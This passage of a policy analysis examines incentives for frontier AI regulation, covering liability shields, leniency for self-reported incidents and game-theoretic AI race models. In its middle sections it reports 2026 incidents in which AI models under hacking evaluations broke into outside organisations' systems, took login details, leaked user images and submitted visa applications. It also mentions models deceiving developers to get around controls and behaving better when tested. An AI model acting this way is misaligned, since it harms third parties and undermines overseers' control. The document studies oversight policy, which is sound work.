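An early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered developers a similar exchange. State-approved private organisations would have certified models, and certification would have helped developers defend against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

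This kind of reward could change a careless developer's behaviour. Suppose the developer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $3 billion in lawsuits over misuse. Protection from those lawsuits would be worth $30 million a year, which would more than cover the cost of the missing safeguards in the European example. It would also appeal to companies that regard a fine as a minor expense.

The developer with the most dangerous product gains the most from a liability shield, because it expects the most lawsuits. The EU's code is most attractive to companies that can easily meet its commitments, so its signatories are at least likely to include the careful ones. A liability shield attracts careful and dangerous developers alike, and only the quality of the audits separates them. If the private auditors compete for developers' fees, they have a reason to keep those audits easy. The threat of losing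 their licence counters this only if the government can spot a lax auditor, which takes much of the same expertise as auditing the developer.

The exchange also gives up lawsuits, which can penalise a developer after the fact for harm that no regulator predicted, and can compensate the victims. Less is lost where lawsuits deter little anyway, for example because victims can't prove that the model made a difference or because the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Ball's plan therefore seems more reasonable for extreme catastrophes than for ordinary misuse, where courts can usually handle the claims and a developer can pay the damages.

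### Does signing make developers safer?

The case for favouring signatories depends on whether signing makes developers safer or at least identifies the safer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are signatories that have had serious failures, but this doesn't show that signatories are worse than holdouts. Both companies put very capable models through demanding tests and disclosed what had happened. A company that tested less would have had less to disclose.

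If signatories had better security than Meta, that would be equally weak evidence of the code's effect. The code might have improved their security, or companies that already had good security might have found it easy to sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so they may already have been doing much of what they promised the EU.

Refusal is also an unreliable sign of danger. Kaplan's complaint was about legal uncertainty and the reach of the commitments. A company could make that complaint while spending heavily on security or use it as an excuse for spending little, and an outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone. xAI accepted the safety chapter, so its refusal doesn't concern safety, and it would be odd for the AI Office to inspect its security more often because of a dispute about copyright. The AI Office should treat a developer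 as a holdout only for the chapters it declined.

Extra scrutiny of holdouts also carries a political risk. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If holdouts face heavy scrutiny simply for refusing, that accusation is hard to deny and the code is not voluntary in practice. The Commission has a better defence if its extra questions fill real gaps in its knowledge. In that case, it should ask a holdout fewer questions once the company has explained its safeguards well, and ask a signatory more questions if its reports are vague.

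Outsiders could check whether the AI Office favours signatories if the Office published the date and subject of each request, whether the recipient had signed the relevant chapter, and why it chose that company. It could withhold companies' names until a case closed. These records would not show anything about safety.

To find out whether signing the code of practice makes developers safer, the AI Office would need to measure something that a developer can't improve by writing a better document. It could have outside experts try to steal a dummy model file from each developer, or run the same tests for dangerous capabilities on every model and count the serious weaknesses each developer had missed. Ideally, the testers wouldn't know who had signed. Repeating the tests over several years would show whether a developer improved after signing, which is more informative than comparing it with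 a different company.

The AI Act's transition rules allow another comparison. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. If a developer maintains both, evaluators could check whether it protects the newer models better and whether the older ones catch up as the deadline approaches. This would measure the law's effect more than the code's, and developers have other reasons to guard their newest models. But if signatories closed the gap sooner than non-signatories, that would be some evidence in favour of the code.

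With so few frontier developers, even good data would leave room for doubt. The AI Office could learn more by choosing at random which signatories receive a full evaluation in a given year and checking whether the others let their safeguards weaken. If they did, the lighter supervision that comes with a signature would be making models less safe.

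## Leniency for developers who report their own failures

Some AI failures leave no trace outside the developer's test logs, so a regulator will hear about them only if the developer reports them. Regulators in other fields encourage such reports through leniency, usually by lowering the fine for a firm that comes forward. The discount has to be large enough to make reporting worthwhile, but the reduced fine must still deter firms from breaking the rules and then confessing.

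### When reporting pays

The standard condition comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A firm that has broken a rule can report it and pay a penalty *r* for certain, or stay silent and face a fine *s* with probability *p*. If it cares only about money, it reports if and only if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

With a 10% chance of discovery and a fine of 100, a firm that has broken a rule will report it only if reporting costs 10 or less. A penalty of exactly 10 for reported violations doesn't weaken deterrence, because the violation costs the firm 10 on average either way. Self-reporting also saves the regulator work. Suppose 300 firms out of 1,000 break the rule and the regulator inspects a tenth of those that haven't reported a violation. It needs 100 inspections if nobody reports and 70 if all the violators do.

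A complete amnesty would go too far because, in the model, any firm that stood to gain from a violation would commit it, report it and pay nothing. The same reasoning applies when harm depends partly on chance, which is closer to the position of an AI developer that takes precautions and reports only if something goes wrong.

Reporting a violation can cost a firm more than the fine. Suppose lost customers and lawyers for a new investigation would cost it another 15, whether it reports the violation or the regulator discovers it. With a fine of 100 and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of staying silent is 10% of 115, or 11.5. Reporting costs 15 even if the regulator waives the whole fine, so the firm stays silent. To get a report, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above about 13%, or raise the fine for a hidden violation above 135.

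A firm often has to search to find out whether it has committed a violation, although Kaplow and Shavell assume that it already knows. Searching can be expensive, and it can be risky if it leaves records that help an inspector find the violation later. Leniency therefore has to make it worthwhile for a developer to look for failures as well as to report them.

### What the US environmental audit policy achieved

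Since 1995, the EPA has offered leniency under its Audit Policy to firms that report their own violations. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, lists nine conditions for a full waiver of punitive fines. The firm must find the violation through its own audit or a similar system, without being legally required to look for it. It must disclose the violation within 21 days, before anyone announces an inspection, and normally correct it within 60 days. The EPA refuses the waiver if the violation caused serious harm or if the same plant had a similar one in the past three years. The other conditions concern cooperation and preventing a recurrence.

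A firm that meets all nine conditions still has to pay back whatever it saved by violating. If it skipped six months of waste sampling, for example, it owes the cost of the sampling. This removes the profit from violating deliberately and then confessing.

The EPA waived the entire penalty in 97% of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 that have penalty data, which are about 70% of the total. But few firms used the policy. In 2005, about 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation, out of roughly 1.1 million that the EPA regulated. The EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 facilities that year.

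The violations firms disclosed also tended to be minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose 2004 study Stafford cites, found that most disclosures from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping. Stafford's own 2005 study of hazardous waste rules found no significant evidence that the federal policy had changed overall compliance. A policy that mostly leads firms to disclose paperwork violations may still be useful, but it gives little reason to expect that leniency alone would get an AI developer to report a serious security failure.

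Stafford (2007) found that disclosing a violation lowered a facility's chance of later inspection, a benefit beyond the waiver. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found that regulators shifted inspections away from firms that disclosed, and that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This is the best evidence that a voluntary report can identify a firm that needs less watching. However, firms chose whether to disclose, so some may have been improving anyway.

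### When a report becomes a way out of the strict group

Leniency can also interfere with escalating enforcement based on a firm's record. Stafford added self-reporting to Harrington's model, in which firms move between a relaxed group and a strict one. In Stafford's version, a firm can deliberately break an ordinary rule, and it can also have accidents, which it discovers only if it pays to check. If it reports an accident while in the strict group, it has a good chance of returning to the relaxed one.

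In Stafford's illustrative figures, the regulator inspects 5% of the time in the relaxed group and 25% in the strict group. A firm in the strict group has a 20% chance of leaving it after a clean inspection and an 80% chance after a self-report. Accidents happen in 5% of rounds, and the fine for one is 10,000 if inspectors find it and 100 if the firm reports it. The fine for breaking the ordinary rule is 1,000.

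Suppose a firm spends 77 per round to obey the ordinary rule and would spend 130 to check for accidents and clean them up. Without leniency for reports, its cheapest policy is to always obey the ordinary rule and never check for accidents. With leniency, it saves money by breaking the ordinary rule whenever it is in the relaxed group, because it can return to that group faster if inspectors catch it. Its compliance with the ordinary rule falls from 100% to about 36%, but it starts checking for accidents while it is in the strict group.

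This happens only if obeying the rule costs the firm between about 76 and 79, and Stafford points out that nobody knows how many real firms fall into such narrow ranges. The opposite can also happen. Some firms that would never have complied start obeying the ordinary rule in the strict group, because the prospect of leaving that group makes it worthwhile. An AI regulator can avoid most of the danger by limiting leniency to the reported failure. A developer that reports a containment failure shouldn't recover its good standing on unrelated rules it chose to break.

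### How leniency exposed a truck cartel

Leniency has uncovered much more serious violations in competition law. In July 2016, the European Commission fined four truck makers €2.93 billion for colluding on prices over 14 years. It had learned of the cartel from a fifth member, MAN, which received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Truck buyers could still sue MAN for damages despite its immunity.

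Leniency suits cartels unusually well because every member knows about the collusion. Each member fears that another will confess first and receive immunity, which raises the expected penalty for silence even without inspections. An AI developer that finds a failure in its own logs has no accomplice who might confess first. The closest equivalents are employees, outside evaluators and the organisations whose systems a model enters. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, as 高 reported, and a developer that expects someone to use it has more reason to report first.

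### What developers must report in Europe and California

EU and Californian law both require incident reporting, so it doesn't depend entirely on leniency. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds deadlines ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, to 15 days for some other harms.

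California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
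- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

These definitions leave out much of what a safety regulator would want to know. A model that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may fall outside all four of California's categories, and Pho found that the law didn't cover OpenAI's breach in July. In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act's research exemption covers models that escape from testing, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises.

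When the duty to report is unclear, a developer's lawyers can in good faith advise against reporting. Defining a reportable failure by what the model did, such as gaining access to a system without its owner's permission, would make the duty easier to apply than defining it by how much harm followed. It would also cover failures that happened to be harmless, which offer lessons without the damage.

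### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The disclosures of the summer 2026 incidents began in different ways. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, detected an intruder in its systems and made this public on 16 July without knowing whose AI model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. It said its security team had also noticed the activity internally.

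Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search the company began because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

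| Date (2026) | Who disclosed | What they disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible | The public |
| 27 July | Anthropic | Its models had entered three organisations' systems | Those it could reach, and its testing partner |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Its models had also used accounts on other companies' services | The public, with direct notices to the services |
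| 30 July | Anthropic | The same three incidents, without naming the organisations | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI | It had missed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach | The public, in a technical report |
| September | OpenAI and outside researchers | Agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, among other episodes | The public |
| 8 October | Anthropic | A model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications | The US State Department |

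The companies' July statements describe notices to victims, partners and software suppliers, but mention no report to a safety regulator. OpenAI also engaged outside reviewers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and Anthropic was discussing a review with METR.

The public disclosures were far from complete. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. Most weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. The August report also made OpenAI's first account look less favourable. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

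The October disclosure had the quickest official consequences. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on a Thursday about the visa applications, none of which the department had processed. By the next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, had declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents. Its statement set no penalty for failing to report, so *s* is zero in Kaplow and Shavell's condition, and the order gives a developer no financial reason to report unless another law supplies one. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did warn that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

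### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as it looked for possible breaches of consumer protection law. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It also planned to make senior AI executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

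CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC launched its investigation in the summer and confirmed it about two weeks before the subpoenas became public. Anthropic's October disclosure therefore can't have started the investigation, although it may have made the FTC's demands broader or more urgent.

### Did openness bring more scrutiny?

There is a reasonable case that disclosure drew regulatory scrutiny. The two companies that published the most about their models' break-ins were the two the FTC subpoenaed, and the AI Office sent both of them formal requests. Anthropic's case is more troubling for anyone who wants developers to report, because the organisations its models broke into might never have found out if Anthropic hadn't searched its old test runs. A rival could conclude that it is safer not to search its own.

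The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how much it tests. Mills notes that the large developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. If regulators treat a high count as a bad record, they penalise companies for testing more.

The opposing view is that serious incidents deserve an investigation no matter who reports them. A company's own account of a break-in covers only what the company found and chose to publish, and many incidents had not yet become public. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents the companies hadn't previously disclosed. On that account, the companies' secrecy drew the FTC's attention at least as much as their openness did. The victims, and customers who relied on the companies'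 safety claims, also have an interest in an independent investigation.

OpenAI's first disclosure was only partly voluntary, because Hugging Face had already gone public and was trying to find out what had attacked it. OpenAI might not have received a full waiver even under the EPA's generous policy, which excludes violations that cause serious harm. Anthropic would have had a better claim, because it found the incidents through its own review and told the victims it could reach within three days. But its models had taken login details from one organisation's systems and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, so the serious-harm exclusion could have applied to Anthropic too.

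The opposing reading seems right that regulators should investigate developers who report their own failures, because a rule that spared them all would let a developer limit an inquiry to whatever it had chosen to reveal. But an investigation is itself a burden on those who report, and the companies that stayed silent appear to have avoided it. The public record doesn't show whether those companies had fewer failures, looked less hard for them or told nobody. It will be clearer how regulators treat openness when they find an incident that a developer knew about and hid. If the penalty is no worse than what OpenAI and Anthropic went through, developers will learn not to report their failures.

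### Keeping disclosure worthwhile without excusing the harm

Failing to report an incident in California currently appears to cost developers little. The maximum penalty is $1 million, so if the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Lawyers could easily charge more than that to answer a 50-page subpoena. At the same chance of discovery, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would face an expected penalty of €30 million under the EU's maximum fine, which leaves far more room for a meaningful discount for self-reporting.

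The most direct remedy is for the regulator to put the same questions to every frontier developer whenever one of them reports a new kind of failure. In the earlier example, suppose 10 of the 15 that a developer loses by reporting comes from the new investigation. If every developer faces that investigation anyway, the developer loses only the other 5 by reporting. Staying silent still carries a 10% chance of losing 105, an expected loss of 10.5, so reporting saves the developer 5.5 on average. This is practical because there are few frontier developers. The questions would also make incidents harder to hide, because a developer would have to lie to the regulator to conceal one.

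Random checks of test logs would further raise the chance of discovery. If outside reviewers had read a random tenth of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, they would have had a 47% chance of picking at least one of the six that reached real systems. If only one run had done so, the chance would have been 10%. The reviewers would also have had to recognise what had happened in the run. Even so, a developer that expected such checks would have a much stronger reason to search its own logs first.

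A regulator should apply the discount only to the punitive part of a penalty. The developer would still have to repair the damage, compensate the victims and give up any profit from skipping a precaution, as polluters do under the Audit Policy. It would also have to fix the cause by a set date. The discount could shrink with each day of delay after discovery and disappear if the developer had ignored earlier warnings or left out incidents it knew about. A regulator would then have weighed OpenAI's missed warnings against its prompt help to Hugging Face.

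The tens of thousands of smaller incidents need different treatment, since a regulator that opened a case for each would have no time for the serious ones. Developers could report them in a confidential quarterly summary, along with the number of tests they ran, so that the regulator could compare rates instead of totals. The regulator would promise not to punish a developer for any incident it reported accurately and corrected. An incident in which a model entered an outsider's systems would never belong in that summary, however little damage the model did, because the owner of those systems has a right to know.

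## Rewards and sanctions in models of an AI race

Most of the enforcement models so far treat each firm on its own, but a safety test sets a developer in a race back more if its rivals skip it. Since 2019, the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors have built several models of such races and used them to compare rewards with sanctions.

### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which two developers race to dominate a market through AI. Safe work costs a developer *c* per round and moves it one step forward. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The race is *W* steps long, so a safe developer needs *W* rounds and an unsafe one needs *W*/*s*. In every round, the two share an income *b* from their existing products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins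 a prize *B*, which the two split if they tie.

A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. (In earlier sections, *p* was the chance of inspection.)

The table uses the slightly simpler payoffs from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. The last column uses their usual values (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000) and a disaster probability of 0.5.

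| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | With *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | 76.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2) | 38.5 |

A developer earns more from unsafe work whatever its rival does, even though unsafe work ends in disaster half the time. Against a safe rival, it earns 76.2 by working unsafely and 51 by working safely. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 38.5 and 0.6 respectively. If both developers therefore choose unsafe work, each earns 38.5, when each could have earned 51 if both had worked safely.

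### Three levels of risk

Han and colleagues don't assume that developers work out the best strategy. They model a population of 100 developers who imitate success. Every so often, one developer compares its average payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × difference)),

where the difference is how much more the other developer earns, and *β* is how strongly earnings influence imitation. With *β* at 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 20 more with a probability of 88%, and one that earns 20 less with a probability of 12%. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

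Two comparisons determine what happens. Both can ignore *b* and *c*, because the prize is so much larger. Developers are better off if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when *B*/(2*W*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe conduct spreads more easily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires *B*/(2*W*) to be greater than (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*), or

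*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78:

- Above 0.78, safe conduct spreads unaided, because disaster ruins unsafe developers too often.
- Below 0.33, unsafe conduct spreads, and developers earn more than they would if everyone were safe.
- Between the two, unsafe conduct spreads although safety would serve developers better.

A disaster probability of 0.5 falls in the middle region. Against an evenly mixed set of rivals, an unsafe developer averages about 57 and a safe one about 26.

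The middle region grows with the number of competitors, since a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. With five developers, safe conduct spreads on its own only if the probability of disaster is above 0.94. If the model is roughly right, the risk of ruining themselves won't be enough to make frontier developers careful.

Nobody has measured *s* or *p* for frontier AI, and which region applies is sensitive to both. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, a 20% chance of disaster falls in the region where unsafe conduct is better. If unsafe work is only 1.1 times as fast, it falls in the middle region, which then runs from 9% to 70%.

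The model also judges which conduct is better only by its effect on developers, leaving out the public. If each disaster harmed outsiders by as much as the whole prize is worth, unsafe conduct would be better overall only when the probability of disaster was below about 11%, instead of 33%. If the harm were ten times the prize, the threshold would be under 2%. Frontier safety laws exist mainly because of harm to outsiders, so the region in which a regulator should welcome unsafe work is probably much smaller than in the model.

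### Why copying the rival fails

Tit for tat sustains cooperation between a firm and its regulator in Scholz's model, but it does not help in the AI race model. When Han and colleagues added a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival, the thresholds did not change.

A developer that copies its rival's previous choice loses to an unsafe rival because it reacts one round too late. The rival gains half a step in the first round. The copier then works unsafely too, so both move at the same speed and the copier stays half a step behind until the rival takes the whole prize. Retaliation raises the copier's payoff from 0.6 to about 2 per round, but it barely affects a rival that expects a prize worth 150 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster. Copying works better in very long races, where the income from each round matters more than the prize.

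People do seem to copy their rivals, however. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a shorter version of the race online. The odds that a player chose unsafe work more than doubled after the rival did, and players who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses. The link with the rival's last move was only borderline (*p* = 0.057) in the regression planned before the experiment.

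Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would act more safely if the maximum risk of losing everything were higher. Players chose unsafe work somewhat less often when the maximum was 60% or 90% than when it was 10%, but their choices did not differ detectably between 60% and 90%. If developers behave similarly, making an already severe consequence harsher may do little to discourage unsafe work while a rival is pulling ahead.

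### Slowing unsafe rivals and speeding up safe ones

In the 2020 model, developers reward and sanction each other by changing how fast the others work. A punisher always works safely, and after a rival's unsafe round it slows that rival down, which also slows the punisher somewhat. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. A rewarder also works safely, and speeds up safe rivals by sharing staff or knowledge, which slows the rewarder somewhat.

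Sanctions can work even when they hurt the punisher as much as the target. Suppose both lose 1 from their speed. The punisher stops moving, but the unsafe rival now needs about 198 rounds to finish instead of 67, so the prize is worth far less per round. Punishers then gain an advantage over unsafe developers at a disaster probability of about 0.60, down from 0.78. Both would have to lose about 1.25 to lower this threshold to 0.5. If both lose 1.5 or more, neither ever finishes, and punishers have the advantage throughout the middle region.

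Developers who punish unsafe conduct may not prevent it permanently. When every developer is safe, punishers earn the same as safe developers who never punish, so their numbers can fall by chance, and unsafe developers can then return. An agency with a legal duty to enforce would be a steadier deterrent.

Sanctions that slow the rival much more than the punisher can suppress useful risk-taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If punishing slows the punisher by only 0.3 and the rival by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher wins the race, so safe conduct can spread even where the risk is low. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers would earn about 69 each, compared with 51 for two safe ones.

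Rewards avoid this problem. Safe developers that never reward anyone still collect rewards from those that do, so they gradually replace the rewarders. Where the risk is low, unsafe developers then replace these non-rewarders, and innovation continues. But in the middle region, rewards reduced unsafe conduct more than sanctions did only when they greatly slowed the rewarder and greatly sped up the recipient. In one such case, a rewarder gives up 1.5 of its own speed to add 3 to a safe rival's. Two developers that reward each other then move at 2.5, compared with 1.5 for an unsafe developer.

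Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that sanctions are more effective when the risk is clearly high. Their case for rewards depends on ignoring harm to outsiders. If a disaster could kill many people, a regulator unsure of the risk has more reason to accept some lost innovation. It is also unclear what reward would make a safe developer two and a half times as fast. Public computing power might help, but lighter paperwork would have far too small an effect.

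### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator that doesn't know the disaster probability can't tell when its sanctions are excessive. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested a way around this problem. Before the race, each developer can offer to work safely. If both offer, the commitment binds them, and a developer that breaks it risks a sanction. A developer that declines can work unsafely without being sanctioned.

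The payoffs in the table show why this can work at a disaster probability of 0.5. Two developers that keep their commitments earn 51 each. If a rival declines to commit, a willing signer also works unsafely, and both earn 38.5. A holdout therefore earns 38.5 against everyone, so signers do better as long as they sometimes meet each other. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two signers still earn 51 each, but two unsafe developers earn about 69 each, so holding out spreads instead. Developers adopt the conduct that suits the risk without a regulator having to estimate it.

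The sanctions target cheats, which sign the commitment but work unsafely, and which would otherwise earn 76.2 against an honest signer. Some cheats survived in the simulations when sanctions were inefficient. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions, which is the closest these models come to an enforcement agency. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the approaches and reports that sanctioning all unsafe work causes over-regulation at low risk, while sanctioning only broken commitments avoids this and still greatly reduces unsafe work in the middle region.

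A commitment also solves the problem facing a developer that copies its rival, because the developer learns before the first round whether the rival intends to be safe. This is an argument for publishing who has signed a code, and for imposing harsher penalties on signatories that break it than on companies that openly refused to sign.

This example is a weaker argument for leaving holdouts alone. Signers in it can compete with a holdout because they abandon safety when they meet one. If they stayed safe, the holdout would earn 76.2 and they would earn 0.6. A regulator worried about catastrophes would hardly want every developer to drop its precautions because one refused to sign. The EU's arrangement differs because the AI Act binds both signatories and holdouts.

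### When some developers have more influence

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Unsafe conduct is less common in these networks, and regulation is still needed, but under fewer conditions.

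They then made the best-connected developers always work safely, starting with the most connected. When unsafe work was 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the probability of disaster was 0.5, converting a small minority led much of the rest of the network to work safely too. This would suit a regulator with few staff, which could concentrate on the developers that others imitate.

The result depends on well-connected developers earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappeared. Frontier AI also has only a handful of companies, and nearly all of them compete directly with one another, so it resembles the basic model more than a large network. The idea may apply better to the many smaller firms that build on the leaders' work.

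### Adding a regulator with fines

We can estimate the fine needed to deter unsafe work by subtracting an expected penalty from the unsafe payoffs in the table. At a disaster probability of 0.5, this penalty must be about 38 per round for safe work to have the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Over the 67 rounds of an unsafe race, the penalty totals roughly 2,500, or a quarter of the prize. If the prize is worth €10 billion and the chance of punishment is 50%, the fine must be about €5 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

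In the 2019 model, developers caught working unsafely lose their ordinary income for that round, and in one variant for later rounds too. Neither penalty changed the results in a short race, because these developers could still win the prize.

An order to stop work is closer than a fine to the sanctions in these models, and it does not harm safe rivals. In the models, an unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds and a safe one in 100, so a delay of more than 33 rounds gives the prize to the safe rival. The power to hold back an AI model until its developer has completed the missing tests may therefore deter unsafe work more than any fine in current law. This works only if the regulator discovers the unsafe work before the race ends. Every developer in the models can see what its rival did in the previous round, but skipped precautions at a real company may stay hidden for years.

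Other models make the regulator a player with its own motives. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, use a game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to comply, and regulators decide whether to enforce. In their main example, a developer whose product users adopt earns 3.5 if it complies. If it doesn't comply, it earns 4, minus a fine of 1.5 if the regulator is strict. The developer therefore does better on average by complying if the chance of facing a strict regulator is above one in three.

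Keeping the regulator strict is difficult. If its only reward for enforcement comes from catching violators, it has no reason to pay for enforcement once developers comply, and they can then start violating again. Users can prevent this by adopting AI only when the regulator has a reputation for strictness. A lenient regulator then loses the benefits of adoption, such as tax revenue, so strictness can benefit the regulator even when all developers comply. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) developed the underlying model in *Trust AI Regulation?* and conclude that such discerning users are vital.

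Buscemi and colleagues also had two language models play all three roles. With GPT-4o, users' conditional trust encouraged strict regulation and safe development, but with Mistral Large it led to little trust. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that newer language models playing the two-developer race followed more extreme policies than people did. Such simulations are therefore weak evidence about real companies.

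Real users would need a way to know how strict the regulator is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers, which may pressure them much as a regulator would. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and AI companies and warns that companies can shift growing risks onto users who stop checking.

These models all reduce a developer's choices to a few strategies. Real developers can be careful about security and careless about testing, or look careful while skipping precautions. The assumption of a single large prize is also questionable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI development assume a winner-takes-all race, although joint safety testing or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could weaken the incentive to rush. If several developers can profit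 from similar AI systems, as they do now, the pressure to skip precautions is lower than the table implies.

### Licences that only compliant developers want

Other research examines whether a regulator can design the rules for market entry so that only compliant companies gain from it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can observe a model's outputs but not its inner workings. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its revenue according to how the model performs in tests.

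Suppose the fee is 15 and the most a provider can earn is 250, as in one experiment. If a non-compliant model has at most a 6% chance of passing, its provider expects to earn no more than the fee and has no reason to enter. A provider whose model has more than a 6% chance expects a profit. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule, because providers that know their models are non-compliant stay away.

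In that experiment, the providers offered models that classify birds in photographs. The non-compliant model relied on the background, labelling a bird "waterbird" when the photograph showed water. Over repeated tests, the compliant provider's licence grew to the full 250, while the other provider never recovered its fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate providers perfectly only if any random mixture of failing models also fails (the set of failing results must be closed too, a technical condition). Many ordinary rules don't meet this requirement. Suppose a model must score at least 70% on each of two tests. One model scores 90% and 60%, and another scores 60% and 90%, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to one of them at random averages 75% on each test and passes. If the regulator tightens the licences until this is unprofitable, it also excludes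 a compliant model that scores 75% on each test. A rule based on the average of the two scores avoids the problem, but lets a very good result on one test make up for a dangerous result on the other.

Frontier safety rules are mostly checklists of this kind, covering security, dangerous capabilities and incident reporting. The regulator could exclude all the mixtures and accept losing some compliant providers, which may be reasonable when a failure could be catastrophic.

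Singh and colleagues also assume that each provider's earnings don't depend on what the others do, so their model contains no race. The scheme needs tests that represent how an AI model behaves in use. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a few hundred samples, and an AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would defeat the scheme.

An entry fee is also less likely to deter developers from submitting dangerous models when the market is large. If a frontier model could earn €10 billion and the fee were €15 million, the fee would deter them only if dangerous models passed no more than 0.15% of the time. If dangerous models passed 5% of the time, which is more realistic, the fee would have to be €500 million, which only the largest developers could afford.

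## When enforcement depends on who the developer is

In the race models, regulators punish developers only for their conduct. In practice, officials may also punish a developer they dislike or spare one they favour, whatever its safety record.

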